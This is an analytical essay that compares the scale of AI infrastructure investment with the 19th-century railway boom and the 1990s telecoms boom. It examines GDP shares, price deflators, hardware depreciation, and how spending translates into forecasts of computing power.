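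Conversions by share of GDP go out of date quickly. Odlyzko's figure of $1.1 trillion for the British peak was based on a US economy of $15 trillion. At the 2026 level, the same share is worth $2.4 trillion. The estimate of $4–5 trillion for the whole mania, from Odlyzko's 2012 paper, is also out of date. Spending from 1844 to 1849 totalled £150 million, or 26% of an average year's GDP, which is equivalent to about $8.6 trillion in 2026. Comparing the older figures with 2026 capex makes AI look about twice as large, relative to the railways, as it should.

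### Which method the charts use

The venture capitalist Tunguz (2025), in *Are We Being Railroaded by AI?*, ranked AI sixth among the largest investments in American history. The ranking and the chart use shares of GDP, with railways at 6.0% and AI at 1.6%. A table beside them also gives amounts in 2025 dollars, which Tunguz converted by consumer prices:

| | Year | 2025 dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
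| Railways | 1870 | $18 billion | 6.0% |
| AI infrastructure | 2024 | $500 billion | 1.6% |

AI spending is 28 times railway spending in the dollar column but only about a quarter of it in the other. Tunguz explains the two methods in a note, using the Second World War as the example, so the mixture is not an error. But someone who copies only the dollar column would get a badly distorted comparison.

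The railway row's $18 billion matches neither Ulmer's figure for 1870 nor the 6% of GDP listed next to it. Ulmer's figure is $380 million, which is about $10 billion at 2026 prices and slightly less at 2025 prices. At 1870 prices, $18 billion is about $700 million, or 9% of that year's GDP. The row also dates the peak to 1870, but it came in 1871.

The date on the AI row is doubtful too. Dividing $500 billion by 1.6% gives about $31 trillion, close to the GDP of $30.5 trillion that Tunguz uses for 2025. Fox cites an estimate of 0.8% of GDP for AI data centres in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025.

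Tunguz calculates that AI spending would have to reach $2.1 trillion in 2030 to match the railways. This assumes that GDP grows by 2.5% a year, which is a normal real rate, but the calculation should use the nominal rate. If nominal GDP grew by 5% a year from $30.5 trillion, it would reach about $39 trillion in 2030, and 6% of that would be $2.3 trillion.

### Falling prices after 1873

A financial panic in 1873 began a long depression in the United States, and prices fell for years. Because of the falling prices, nominal GDP shrank by 5% between 1873 and 1876 even though real output grew by 4%.

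Deflation makes later building look smaller in nominal terms than it was. Railway spending fell 52%, from $262 million in 1873 to $125 million in 1879. Prices fell 29% over the same period by Ulmer's index of construction costs, so real spending fell only 33%. In the next boom, spending peaked at $440 million in 1881, which was 5% above the 1871 peak in nominal terms and 19% above it in real terms.

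Measuring railway investment as a share of GDP corrects for a general fall in prices, but not for a fall in the price of railways relative to everything else. Fishlow found that the price of steel rails fell from $67.52 a ton in 1880 to $29.25 in 1889. Ulmer's index missed most of this fall because its metals component included items such as door knobs, butcher knives and files, but not steel rails.

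The choice of deflator changes even the direction of the trend. By Ulmer's index, construction costs fell by only 3% between 1880 and 1889, and real spending fell by 17%. Fishlow thought that a properly weighted index might have fallen by as much as 30%, in which case real spending rose:

(227 ÷ 282) ÷ 0.70 = 1.15

The 15% increase comes from the same nominal figures of $282 million and $227 million. BEA's computer price index may similarly miss the falling cost of AI computing power.

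### Counting miles instead of dollars

Miles of track are a physical measure, so they need no deflator. Fishlow's figures for the length of the network at the end of 1869, 1879 and 1889 provide a decade-by-decade check on Ulmer's spending figures.

| | 1870–79 | 1880–89 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal spending (Ulmer) | $2.15 billion | $2.71 billion | +26% |
| Spending in 1929 dollars (Ulmer) | $4.33 billion | $6.12 billion | +42% |
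| Main track added (Fishlow) | 39,722 miles | 74,710 miles | +88% |
| All track added, in standard miles (Fishlow) | 41,733 miles | 84,910 miles | +103% |

Railways added nearly twice as much main track in the 1880s as in the 1870s, while nominal spending rose only 26%. Ulmer's deflator accounts for a small part of the difference. Some of the rest comes from the fall in rail prices that the deflator missed, and some probably comes from errors in the spending figures. Comparing track with spending is a valid check only over long periods, because Ulmer used track mileage to fill in the years between samples, so the two sources are not independent from year to year.

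The last row of the table adjusts for quality. Fishlow counted each mile of siding or second track as half a mile, and gave more weight to track with heavier rails. A mile across the prairie cost less than one through the Rocky Mountains, but Fishlow found that allowing for regional costs raised the estimated growth of the network from 1870 to 1890 only from 200% to 215%.

These adjustments are small because track changed slowly. Fishlow estimated that an average mile in 1889 embodied less than 5% more resources than one in 1869. AI chips have improved much faster, so counting chips would be a much worse way to measure the AI boom than counting miles is for the railway boom.

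Even for railways, miles of track measure the size of the network but not how much it could carry. Freight traffic rose from 11.7 billion ton-miles (one ton carried one mile) in 1870 to 80 billion in 1890, and each mile of track carried about twice as much. Over the same period, the average charge per ton-mile fell from 2.18 cents to 0.92 cents, or about 4% a year. The price of AI computing power fell about 31% a year up to the end of 2025.

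### Gross and net investment

Rapid improvement also makes AI equipment lose its value quickly. Gross investment is everything that companies spend on long-lived assets in a year. Net investment subtracts depreciation, which here includes obsolescence as well as wear:

net investment = gross investment − depreciation

For 1871, Ulmer put depreciation at $62 million, which leaves $358 million of net investment, or 85% of the gross figure. The ratio was high because Ulmer assumed that railway property lasted fifty years on average, though some of it wore out sooner. Fishlow assumed that locomotives and freight cars lasted 20 years, and left out rails and sleepers because railways replaced them so often. Embankments, cuttings and culverts lost only about 1% of their value a year, so Kedrosky's phrase "century-long infrastructure" fits these earthworks better than the trains.

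The hyperscalers write off their servers over five or six years, but the investment firm Research Affiliates thinks the true life of AI chips is shorter. The firm's *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026) starts from a forecast of $650 billion in gross capex in 2026 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which the companies' later guidance has overtaken. Net investment is about $215 billion if the equipment lasts three years and about $125 billion if it lasts two.

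The method seems to be a simple one. Spending was about $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. Charging a third of each year's spending as depreciation, starting in the year of purchase, gives

650 − (650 + 410 + 250) ÷ 3 = $213 billion

which is almost exactly the firm's figure. This calculation treats the whole of capex as if it were chips. At Microsoft, about a third of capex in the first half of 2026 went on buildings and other long-lived assets. The right-hand column below gives the long-lived third a life of 20 years and ignores buildings older than 2022. The five-year figure in the middle column applies the firm's apparent method to a longer life.

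| Life of the hardware | Net investment in 2026 if all capex has that life | Net investment with buildings counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $125 billion | $270 billion |
| 3 years | $215 billion | $330 billion |
| 5 years | $325 billion | $405 billion |

Counting buildings separately raises the three-year estimate from a third of gross capex to about half, or 1.0% of GDP. American railways' net investment in 1871 was 4.7% of GDP. The railway boom was 2.7 times as large as hyperscaler capex in gross terms and more than four times as large in net terms. The true gap is slightly wider, because hyperscalers count replacement servers as capex, while the railways' accounts left out replacement trains. The locomotives and cars that railways scrapped in the 1870s were worth about $70 million at Fishlow's prices, or 3% of the spending Ulmer recorded for that decade.

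### How long AI chips keep their value

The three-year life is based on rental prices. Research Affiliates reports that the hourly rent of an H100 fell from a 2024 peak of nearly $8 to less than $3 in late 2025 and less than $1 in early 2026. By the firm's figures, an H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year and a loss of over $4,400 in its fourth (Tully, 2026, *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*). The firm also argues that a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity has a strong reason to replace old chips, since newer ones do more work with the same power.

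The result is sensitive to the rent. The lowest figure comes from the spot market, where owners sell spare capacity at short notice, while the hyperscalers' standard rates were still $2–3 in December 2025. The firm assumes that customers use a chip 60% of the time, so an extra dollar of hourly rent would bring in

8,760 hours × 0.6 × $1 = $5,256

a year, more than enough to turn the fourth-year loss into a profit. The loss also includes a charge for the chip's original price, which the owner has already paid. A chip that earns more than its running costs is worth keeping, and Research Affiliates accepts that a four-year-old H100 still does.

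Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that the company's chips, servers and network equipment have a useful life of five to six years, Tully reports. Owners can move older chips to less demanding work, and a shortage of computing power keeps them in use for longer. Research Affiliates and Amazon both have an interest in how long this equipment is thought to last. Research Affiliates, which oversees strategies worth about $200 billion, may gain clients if investors lose confidence in the largest technology shares, and Amazon reports higher profits when it spreads the cost of its servers over more years.

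A three-year life is plausible for the period in which a chip earns an exceptional return, but too short for the period in which it does useful work. Which of the two matters depends on the purpose. An investor who wants to know whether capex adds to the value of the company should subtract the full loss of value. Someone estimating computing capacity should subtract much less, because the progress that makes old chips obsolete also makes them cheap to replace. At the rate of improvement up to the end of 2025, computing power that cost $100 would cost only about $33 to replace three years later:

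$100 × 0.69³ = $33

Research Affiliates writes that a company with a three-year hardware life must replace a third of its equipment each year just to maintain capacity. A third of its chips would indeed reach the end of their lives each year, but the replacements would cost far less than the originals did.

Short asset lives also make net investment fall quickly when spending slows. Four years after the 1871 peak, American railways had cut gross spending by 75%, but their net investment was still positive at $27 million. By the firm's three-year method, the hyperscalers' net investment would be about −$65 billion if they cut capex by a third in 2027, from $650 billion to $433 billion.

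## The telecommunications boom of 1996 to 2001

American businesses spent about $123 billion on communications equipment in 2000, 74% more than in 1996. By 2002 they had cut that spending by 32%. Equipment prices were falling throughout, so after adjustment with the official price index, spending rose 107% and then fell 24%. Later research found that prices had fallen about three times as fast as the official index showed, which makes the real boom larger and the real bust smaller than these adjusted figures.

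AI investment is now a larger share of GDP than technology investment was during the boom of the late 1990s. Some comparisons from 2025 showed the opposite, and others compared the two booms using data series that don't match.

### Spending in nominal and constant dollars

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition while fibre optics and mobile networks were improving quickly. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. Its series for real investment in communications equipment, in 1996 dollars, rose from about $62 billion a year in 1996 to more than $135 billion by 2000, according to *The Capex Cycle* (2026).

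The table below uses newer data. It combines the price index in BEA's *Private fixed investment in equipment and software* with the quantity index in BEA's *Real private fixed investment in equipment and software*. Both indexes equal 100 in 2017, when businesses spent $135.6 billion by BEA's count, so nominal spending in 2000 was

$135.6 billion × 0.207 × 4.39 = $123 billion

| Year | Nominal | Price index (1996 = 100) | Real, in 1996 dollars | Real, in 2017 dollars |
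|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $63 billion | 101.9 | $62 billion | $12.0 billion |
| 1996 | $71 billion | 100.0 | $71 billion | $13.6 billion |
| 1997 | $80 billion | 99.2 | $81 billion | $15.5 billion |
| 1998 | $87 billion | 93.5 | $93 billion | $17.9 billion |
| 1999 | $99 billion | 87.4 | $113 billion | $21.7 billion |
| 2000 | $123 billion | 84.3 | $146 billion | $28.1 billion |
| 2001 | $109 billion | 79.7 | $137 billion | $26.3 billion |
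| 2002 | $84 billion | 74.9 | $112 billion | $21.5 billion |

The last two columns describe the same purchases and grow at the same rate. The figures in 2017 prices are about a fifth as large because official prices fell by 81% between 1996 and 2017. A real level therefore means little without its base year, especially for equipment whose price has changed this much.

Telephone companies' own capital spending, a separate series with a similar peak, was roughly $120 billion in 2000. It includes buildings and cable as well as equipment, but excludes the office telephone systems and computer networks that other businesses bought. *The Capex Cycle* converts the $120 billion to $213 billion in today's dollars, though at October 2026 consumer prices it is about $235 billion. The same share of GDP would be about $380 billion in 2026, roughly half of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend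 worldwide.

### What the official index missed

Nominal spending on communications equipment grew by 94% between 1995 and 2000, faster than spending on computers. In official real terms, however, it grew less than half as much as spending on computers, because BEA estimated that communications equipment prices fell by only 3.7% a year, while computer prices fell by more than 20% a year.

Doms (2005), in *Communications Equipment*, doubted that the difference was so large. The producer price index for communications equipment barely moved during the 1990s, even though the technology changed enormously. Prices were hard to collect because a few manufacturers sold to a few telephone companies and published no catalogues. Doms used data from research firms that tracked individual products.

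Fibre optics improved fastest. In 1996 a single strand of fibre could carry at most 2.5 gigabits a second. Manufacturers then began selling equipment that sent several wavelengths of light down the same strand, each carrying its own signal. By 2000 a system with 40 wavelengths could carry 100 gigabits a second.

According to Doms, a terminal for one end of the fibre with 32 channels of 2.5 gigabits each cost $1.32 million in 1998. In 2001, a terminal with 32 channels of 10 gigabits each cost $1.35 million. The price per gigabit of capacity fell by 74%, from about $16,500 to $4,200.

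Doms's price index for terminals fell by only 52% over those three years. The index uses the matched-model method, which tracks price changes only within each model, so it excludes the gain to companies that later switched to the faster terminal. That terminal was already on sale in 1998 at $2.53 million, with four times the capacity of the slower one for less than twice the price.

Overall, fibre-optic equipment prices fell by 12.4% a year from 1994 to 2001, more slowly than the equipment's reputation suggests. The new multi-wavelength equipment made up little of the spending before 1997, and weak competition kept the prices of other equipment high until about 2000.

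| Fibre-optic equipment | 1996 | 1998 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal spending | $5.1 billion | $9.1 billion | $22.1 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Price index (1998 = 1) | 1.21 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Real spending, in 1998 dollars | $4.2 billion | $9.1 billion | $30.8 billion | $22.1 billion |

In 2001 nominal spending fell by 46% and real spending by 28%. Prices fell that year partly because of the bust, as equipment from bankrupt companies flooded the market. The price of one common device for combining signals fell by nearly half. Buyers got more for their money, but this part of the deflator's fall does not reflect technical progress.

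Doms combined these results with earlier studies of mobile phones, telephone switches and office networks. Many products still had no good price data, so Doms made three sets of assumptions about them. Depending on the assumptions, overall prices fell by 6.4%, 8.3% or 10.6% a year from 1994 to 2000, compared with 3.0% in BEA's index.

*Prices for Communications Equipment* (Byrne and Corrado, 2015) later covered more products, with new price measures for 16 types of equipment, some of which became 15–20% cheaper each year. *Recent Trends in Communications Equipment Prices* (Byrne and Corrado, 2015) estimated that prices overall fell 11.3% a year from 1995 to 2000, compared with 3.7% in BEA's index. The indexes differ in scope, as Byrne and Corrado's includes purchases by households and governments, while BEA's includes navigational and medical instruments. Leaving out household spending on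 mobile phones narrows the gap only from 7.6 to 7.3 percentage points.

BEA has since accepted part of the criticism. Its *Improved Estimates of the National Income and Product Accounts* (2018) lists better price indexes for communications equipment among its changes. The index now falls by 8.5% a year from 2005 to 2010, compared with the 3.7% Byrne and Corrado had found before the revision. But it still falls by only 3.7% a year for 1995–2000, so the official figures for the boom itself still have the old problem.

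### How a faster-falling deflator changes the boom

Nominal spending in 2000 was 1.94 times its 1995 level. BEA's price index fell to 0.83 of its starting value over the same period, which gives real growth of

1.94 ÷ 0.83 = 2.3

times. At Byrne and Corrado's rate, prices fell to 0.887⁵ = 0.55 of their starting value:

1.94 ÷ 0.55 = 3.5

The table applies the same method to the bust, using Byrne and Corrado's average price fall of 10.9% a year for 2000–2005.

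| Deflator | Price change, 1995–2000 | Real investment, 1995–2000 | Real investment, 2000–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal) | – | +94% | −32% |
| Consumer prices | +13% | +72% | −35% |
| BEA's equipment index | −17% | +135% | −24% |
| Byrne and Corrado's index | −45% | +254% | −14% |

A telephone company's lenders would have cared most about the first two rows, because loans are repaid in money, while someone estimating how much equipment the country had installed needed the last two. The true figure for the boom is probably below 254%, because BEA's category includes instruments that Byrne and Corrado did not study. Doms's three indexes would put real investment in 2000 at 2.7, 3.0 or 3.4 times its 1995 level.

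The correction matters much less for GDP. Communications equipment averaged about 0.9% of GDP from 1994 to 2000, and Doms calculated that using even the fastest-falling price index would have added less than 0.1 percentage points a year to measured GDP growth.

### Dollars spent and capacity installed

Even Byrne and Corrado's index does not measure how much data the new networks could carry. That capacity grew much faster than real spending.

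| | 2000 as a multiple of 1996 |
|---|---|
| Nominal spending on fibre-optic equipment | 4.3 |
| Real spending, by Doms's index | 7.3 |
| Internet traffic, doubling each year | 16 |
| Maximum capacity of one strand of fibre | 40 |

The traffic figure follows from Odlyzko's finding, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), that traffic doubled every year for most of the boom. Many companies believed traffic was doubling every hundred days, which is more than twelvefold a year. Sixteenfold growth in traffic was not enough to fill the network, because each strand could carry 40 times as much and companies were laying many more strands. It would have been enough if capacity had grown only in line with real spending.

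*The Capex Cycle* reports that companies had laid more than 80 million miles of fibre in the United States by the early 2000s, and that most of it went unused for years. The price of long-distance capacity fell by around 90% on some measures. Equipment in use also had spare capacity. Doms reports that the average multi-wavelength terminal could hold 42 channels but had only 12 installed.

Better equipment may have hastened the collapse. A company whose route was filling up could add wavelengths to a fibre strand it already used, which Doms notes was cheaper than lighting another one. Each improvement in equipment therefore reduced the need for fibre that competitors had just buried.

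This is also a reason not to use maximum capacity as a deflator, since it would count each of the 30 empty channels as much real investment as each of the 12 in use. Buyers paid something for the option to expand, but much less than for working channels.

### The Richmond Fed's comparison with AI

The Richmond Fed returned to the subject in October 2025 with *Seeing Double* (O'Trakoun, 2025), which compared real investment in communications equipment from the start of 1995 with real investment in "information processing equipment and software" from the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. It also compared telecoms buildings and other structures with data-centre construction. The table gives the first, sixth and last of the 11 quarters O'Trakoun listed, as annual rates in 2017 dollars.

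| Quarter | Communications equipment, 1990s | Information processing equipment and software, 2020s | Telecoms structures, 1990s | Data centres, 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 1995 / Q4 2022 | $11.8 billion | $1,199 billion | $19.9 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Q2 1996 / Q1 2024 | $13.4 billion | $1,258 billion | $19.5 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Q3 1997 / Q2 2025 | $16.2 billion | $1,478 billion | $21.4 billion | $25.4 billion |
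| Growth | +37% | +23% | +8% | +192% |

O'Trakoun concluded that equipment investment had grown at a similar pace in the two booms, but that its level was notably higher in the AI boom. Data-centre construction had risen much faster than telecoms construction, which did not surge until 1999.

The two equipment series don't match because the older one covers a single type of equipment, while the newer one covers all the computers, communications equipment, medical scanners and software that American businesses buy. BEA's annual total for the newer category was already $1,183 billion in 2022, almost all of it unrelated to generative AI.

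In the last quarter listed, the AI column is 91 times the telecoms column. The table below shows that most of that gap comes from the choice of series and base year. The whole category was worth $317 billion in 1997, according to BEA, and $1,352 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter of 2025.

| Comparison of Q2 2025 with 1997 | Ratio |
|---|---|
| O'Trakoun's two series, in 2017 dollars | 91 |
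| The same two series, in nominal dollars | 16 |
| The whole category in both periods, in nominal dollars | 4.3 |
| The whole category in both periods, as a share of GDP | 1.2 |

Pricing 1990s telecoms equipment at its very low 2017 price accounts for most of the drop from 91 to 16. Construction costs, by contrast, have risen since 2017, so the $40.4 billion of nominal data-centre construction that IEEE ComSoc gives for the second quarter of 2025 is only $25.4 billion in O'Trakoun's table. Constant dollars therefore exaggerate AI's lead in equipment and understate it in buildings.

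The finding that telecoms and AI investment grew at similar rates is also weak. In O'Trakoun's own figures, telecoms investment grew by about 13% a year and the AI series by about 9%. The telecoms figures also end in the third quarter of 1997, the year Couper and colleagues say the boom began, so they leave out the fastest growth.

Computers are a better match for telecoms equipment because they include AI servers. According to the BEA, businesses spent $160 billion on computers in 2022 and $271 billion in 2025. The table compares three years of nominal growth in each boom.

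| | 1997–2000 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All information processing equipment and software | +42% | +28% |
| Communications equipment then, computers now | +54% | +69% |

Investment across the whole category grew faster in the technology boom of the 1990s than in the AI boom, although investment in the equipment central to each boom has grown faster with AI. Much of the difference is due to software, which is the largest part of the category and has grown slowly compared with computers. Rainey reported that real investment in software grew at an annual rate of 9.6% in the third quarter of 2026, about a quarter of the rate for computers.

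In official real terms, the narrower comparison comes close to O'Trakoun's conclusion. Real investment in communications equipment grew by 82% from 1997 to 2000, and Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* found that real investment in computers had risen by 77% since ChatGPT's launch. But both figures depend on price indexes that probably miss quality improvements, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

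### Why the shares of GDP differ

Investment as a share of GDP can be compared across years without a deflator, but analysts disagree about what spending to count. Kedrosky estimated that spending on AI data centres was 1.2% of GDP in 2025, compared with a peak of 1% for telecoms, so by his measure the AI boom was already larger.

Justin Fox reached a different conclusion in an October 2025 article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), writing that AI had "yet to become quite the force that tech and telecom were". He used information processing equipment and software, which came to 4.4% of GDP in the second quarter of 2025, below its peak of 4.6% at the end of 2000. Jason Furman used the same category and rounded its share to 4%.

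Fox noticed that this category had risen by only 0.4% of GDP since 2023, while one estimate of AI data-centre spending had risen by 1%. He attributed most of the gap to imports, wrongly thinking that BEA left them out of investment. His other suggestion, that companies had cut back on other technology to pay for AI, is more likely. The AI estimate also includes buildings, which Fox's category excludes.

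Vanguard, the investment company, instead measures how much each industry's share of GDP rose from the start of its boom. In its chart, telecoms gained about 1.2 percentage points by the sixth year, and AI gained about 1.1 points before the end of its fourth. This measure excludes what businesses were already spending before the boom, so it suits comparisons of the two booms. But the result depends heavily on the starting date, which is easier to choose for AI than for telecoms.

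Other totals are larger because they include more. According to Fortune (2026), the investment firm Apollo put 2026 hyperscaler capex at about $646 billion, or 2% of US GDP, but some of that money goes on data centres abroad. Apricitas arrived at 3.5% by including software as well as computers and data-centre buildings.

| Source | What it counts | AI boom | 1990s boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kedrosky | AI data centres; telecoms investment | 1.2% (2025) | 1% |
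| Fox | All information processing equipment and software | 4.4% (Q2 2025) | 4.6% (Q4 2000) |
| Furman | The same category | 4% (first half of 2025) | – |
| Vanguard | Rise in share since the boom began | about 1.1 points | about 1.2 points |
| Apollo, in Fortune | Hyperscalers' worldwide capex | 2% (2026 forecast) | – |
| Apricitas | Data-centre buildings, computers and software | 3.5% | – |

IEEE ComSoc says that companies spent about 1% of GDP on fibre "over half a decade", which averages around 0.2% of GDP a year. Kedrosky's 1% for telecoms is a single year's spending, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

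EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports a much higher share, an average of 3.63% of GDP through 2032, from a paper published by the Brookings Institution. This figure is a forecast for eight years of spending and includes power systems, so it shouldn't be compared with the 2025 figures.

### The 2025 claims that no longer hold

Fox's comparison went out of date within months. BEA's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* shows nominal spending rising from an annual rate of $1,352 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $1,562 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The latter figure is 4.8–4.9% of GDP, above the peak of 2000. Spending on computers rose by roughly another $70 billion by the third quarter. If the rest of the category only grew as fast as the economy, the category's share of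 GDP had reached about 5% by then.

The narrower hardware figures show a similar pattern. Spending on computers and communications equipment was about 2.2% of GDP in 2000, based on the figures in Doms. Klein's 2.5% for the third quarter of 2026 also includes data-centre shells, so the lead in hardware alone is smaller than the difference between the two figures.

Fox also observed that Amazon's capex had not yet matched its late-1999 peak of 17.5% of revenue, but was about to. *The Capex Cycle* estimates the ratio at about 25% in 2026.

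Fox's claim that technology spending increased much more in the 1990s than during the AI boom probably still holds. The broad category rose from 3.3% of GDP in 1995 to 4.6% at the end of 2000, a gain of 1.3 percentage points. Since 2023 it has gained about one point, although in roughly half the time.

BEA could still revise the recent figures. Chinn (2026) found in *Nonresidential Fixed Investment in the DotCom Boom/Bust* that data published in early 2001 showed real business investment growing at an annual rate of 19.1% in the first quarter of 2000, but the current estimate for that quarter is 14.4%. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 12.7%, which looks close to the revised dot-com figure but is well below the one published in 2001. A revision is less likely to overturn the comparison by share of GDP, because BEA would have to lower its estimate of technology spending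 by about 8% to bring the share down from 5% to its 2000 peak.

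## What corrected figures imply for forecasts of computing power

Many forecasts of AI progress start from a budget. The forecaster estimates how much companies will spend, then converts the money into computing power:

growth in computing power bought = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

If spending rises by 60% in a year and a dollar buys 45% more computing power, buyers obtain 1.60 × 1.45 = 2.3 times as much computing power as the year before. Mixing real and nominal dollars in this formula causes an error of only a few per cent a year, but using a price trend from the wrong period can cause a much larger one.

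TrendForce expects nominal capex at nine cloud companies to rise by 60% in 2027. That year's spending would buy about 2.3 times as much computing power as in 2026 if component prices stay level, or about 1.9 times as much if memory prices rise as TrendForce expects.

### The identity applied to chip sales

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after adjustment for inflation. Real spending on chips must then have grown each year by a factor of

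2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.7

The nominal rate of 1.45 gives 72% a year, which is also how fast hyperscaler capex grew up to the end of 2025.

The match is partly luck, because the two trends cover different periods. The price trend includes the slow stretch before mid-2024 and ends in 2025, while the sales trend starts in 2024 and runs into 2026. They also seem to use different units. In Epoch AI's sales data, a B300 chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the same as a B200, whereas the price trend includes the B300's higher 4-bit speed. If performance is measured at 8-bit speeds, performance per dollar grows about 1.4-fold a year, and the implied growth in real spending is 1.8-fold.

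Taking both terms from one dataset and one year avoids these problems. In estimates that Epoch AI produced in January 2026, chipmakers sold computing power equal to 1.36 million H100s in the third quarter of 2024 and 3.89 million a year later, an increase of 2.86 times. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, spending rose from $28.9 billion to $51.2 billion, or 1.77 times:

2.86 ÷ 1.77 = 1.62

Performance per dollar thus rose by about 62% as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. A forecaster who knew the spending in advance but used the 45% trend would have predicted 2.6 times as much computing power, when the actual figure was 2.9 times.

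The identity also applies to single machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar grew about 1.3-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold, which implies that performance per dollar grows 1.4-fold. These rates are close to 1.45, but over five years, 1.3-fold annual growth multiplies performance per dollar by 3.7 and 1.45-fold growth multiplies it by 6.4.

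### Capacity sold and total capacity

Epoch AI has also published a faster growth rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It describes this as growth in total available capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so the figure measures growth in the capacity added each quarter, as the 2.5-fold rate does. The 3.3-fold rate is higher because it covers a longer period that includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold.

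The total is the sum of the sales. The table below is in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. The 2025 row uses Epoch AI's later estimate of about 20 million sold in all, and the last row assumes that 2026 sales followed the 2.5-fold trend.

| Year | Sold during the year | Total sold since 2022 | Growth in yearly sales | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 million | 1.6 million | – | – |
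| 2024 | 5.3 million | 6.9 million | 4.1-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million | 2.5-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 2026, on trend | 33 million | 53 million | 2.5-fold | 2.6-fold |

When sales growth slows, total computing power keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because it started from a small base. If sales then grow at a steady rate, growth in the total gradually falls to that rate. A forecast that multiplies the existing total by the growth in sales will therefore be slightly too low in the years after a slowdown.

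The growth rates for 2024 are too high, because the 2023 row covers only Nvidia and Google. Sales by those two companies alone grew 3.1-fold in 2024. Epoch AI considers the missing makers' effect on its 3.3-fold trend minimal. But in its data, AMD, Amazon and Huawei supplied a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024, so the true rate was probably somewhat lower.

Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

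### The leading labs' share

The computing power available to one AI company can grow much faster than the world's. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold growth a year. That was still only 10–15% of the computing power running worldwide. For a single company, the identity needs another term:

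growth in a lab's computing power = growth in world spending × growth in performance per dollar × growth in the lab's share

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot increase their share of the world's computing power forever. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total.

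Labs mostly rent their chips, so the computing power they can buy also depends on rental prices. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If each dollar again bought a third more, the tripled budget would buy about four times the computing power. But by May rents had risen by about 30%, and at those rents the budget would buy only about three times as much (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Long-term contracts presumably protect OpenAI from part of the increase.

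### Forecasts made in dollars

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the computing estimates for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It puts data-centre spending at $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. These are effectively nominal dollars, since Dean works from budgets that companies had announced. Dean assumes that performance per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year in one part of the forecast and 1.5-fold in another.

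The money is not where the forecast starts, however. Dean first estimates how fast manufacturers can expand the production of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors. Both would double each year, but harder manufacturing reduces the gain to about 1.65-fold. Better chip designs add another 1.35-fold:

1.65 × 1.35 = 2.2

Dean rounds this to 2.25-fold growth a year in the world's total, which would reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

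The forecast for computing power has held up better than the one for spending. Dean expected sales of 11 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 25 million in 2026, compared with about 13 million and, if the trend continued, 33 million. The spending totals are harder to compare because Dean counts only AI data centres, but the growth rates are informative:

| Growth in 2026 | Spending | Computing power sold | Computing power per dollar |
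|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Late-2026 estimates | 2.1-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.2-fold |

The second row combines TrendForce's forecast for nine cloud companies with Epoch AI's sales trend. Spending grew much faster than Dean expected, but computing power grew only slightly faster, as one would expect if part of the extra money went to higher prices.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, written in 2025 for Google DeepMind, extrapolates existing trends to the end of the decade. By then the computer cluster for training a leading model would cost about $200 billion, which Epoch AI compares with present-day US GDP. That comparison makes sense only if the $200 billion is also in present-day dollars. With inflation of 3% a year for five years, the nominal cost would be

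$200 billion × 1.03⁵ = $232 billion

Inflation matters little to these forecasts. If the cost of leading clusters keeps growing 1.9-fold a year, the rate reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, it rises by 16% in about three months. The forecast that the world's installed capacity would grow 2.3-fold a year already looks low, since capacity roughly tripled in 2025.

In its article on the leading labs, Epoch AI converts dollars to computing capacity more directly. It starts from nominal capex growth of about 70% a year, assumes that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and concludes that capacity will grow two- to threefold. These rates imply a central figure of 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2. The sales trend of 2.5-fold falls within Epoch AI's range, but the spending forecast behind that range was too low. In June 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported a projection of $770 billion for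 five hyperscalers in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. By the end of October, guidance for the four largest companies, excluding Oracle, had reached $720–740 billion.

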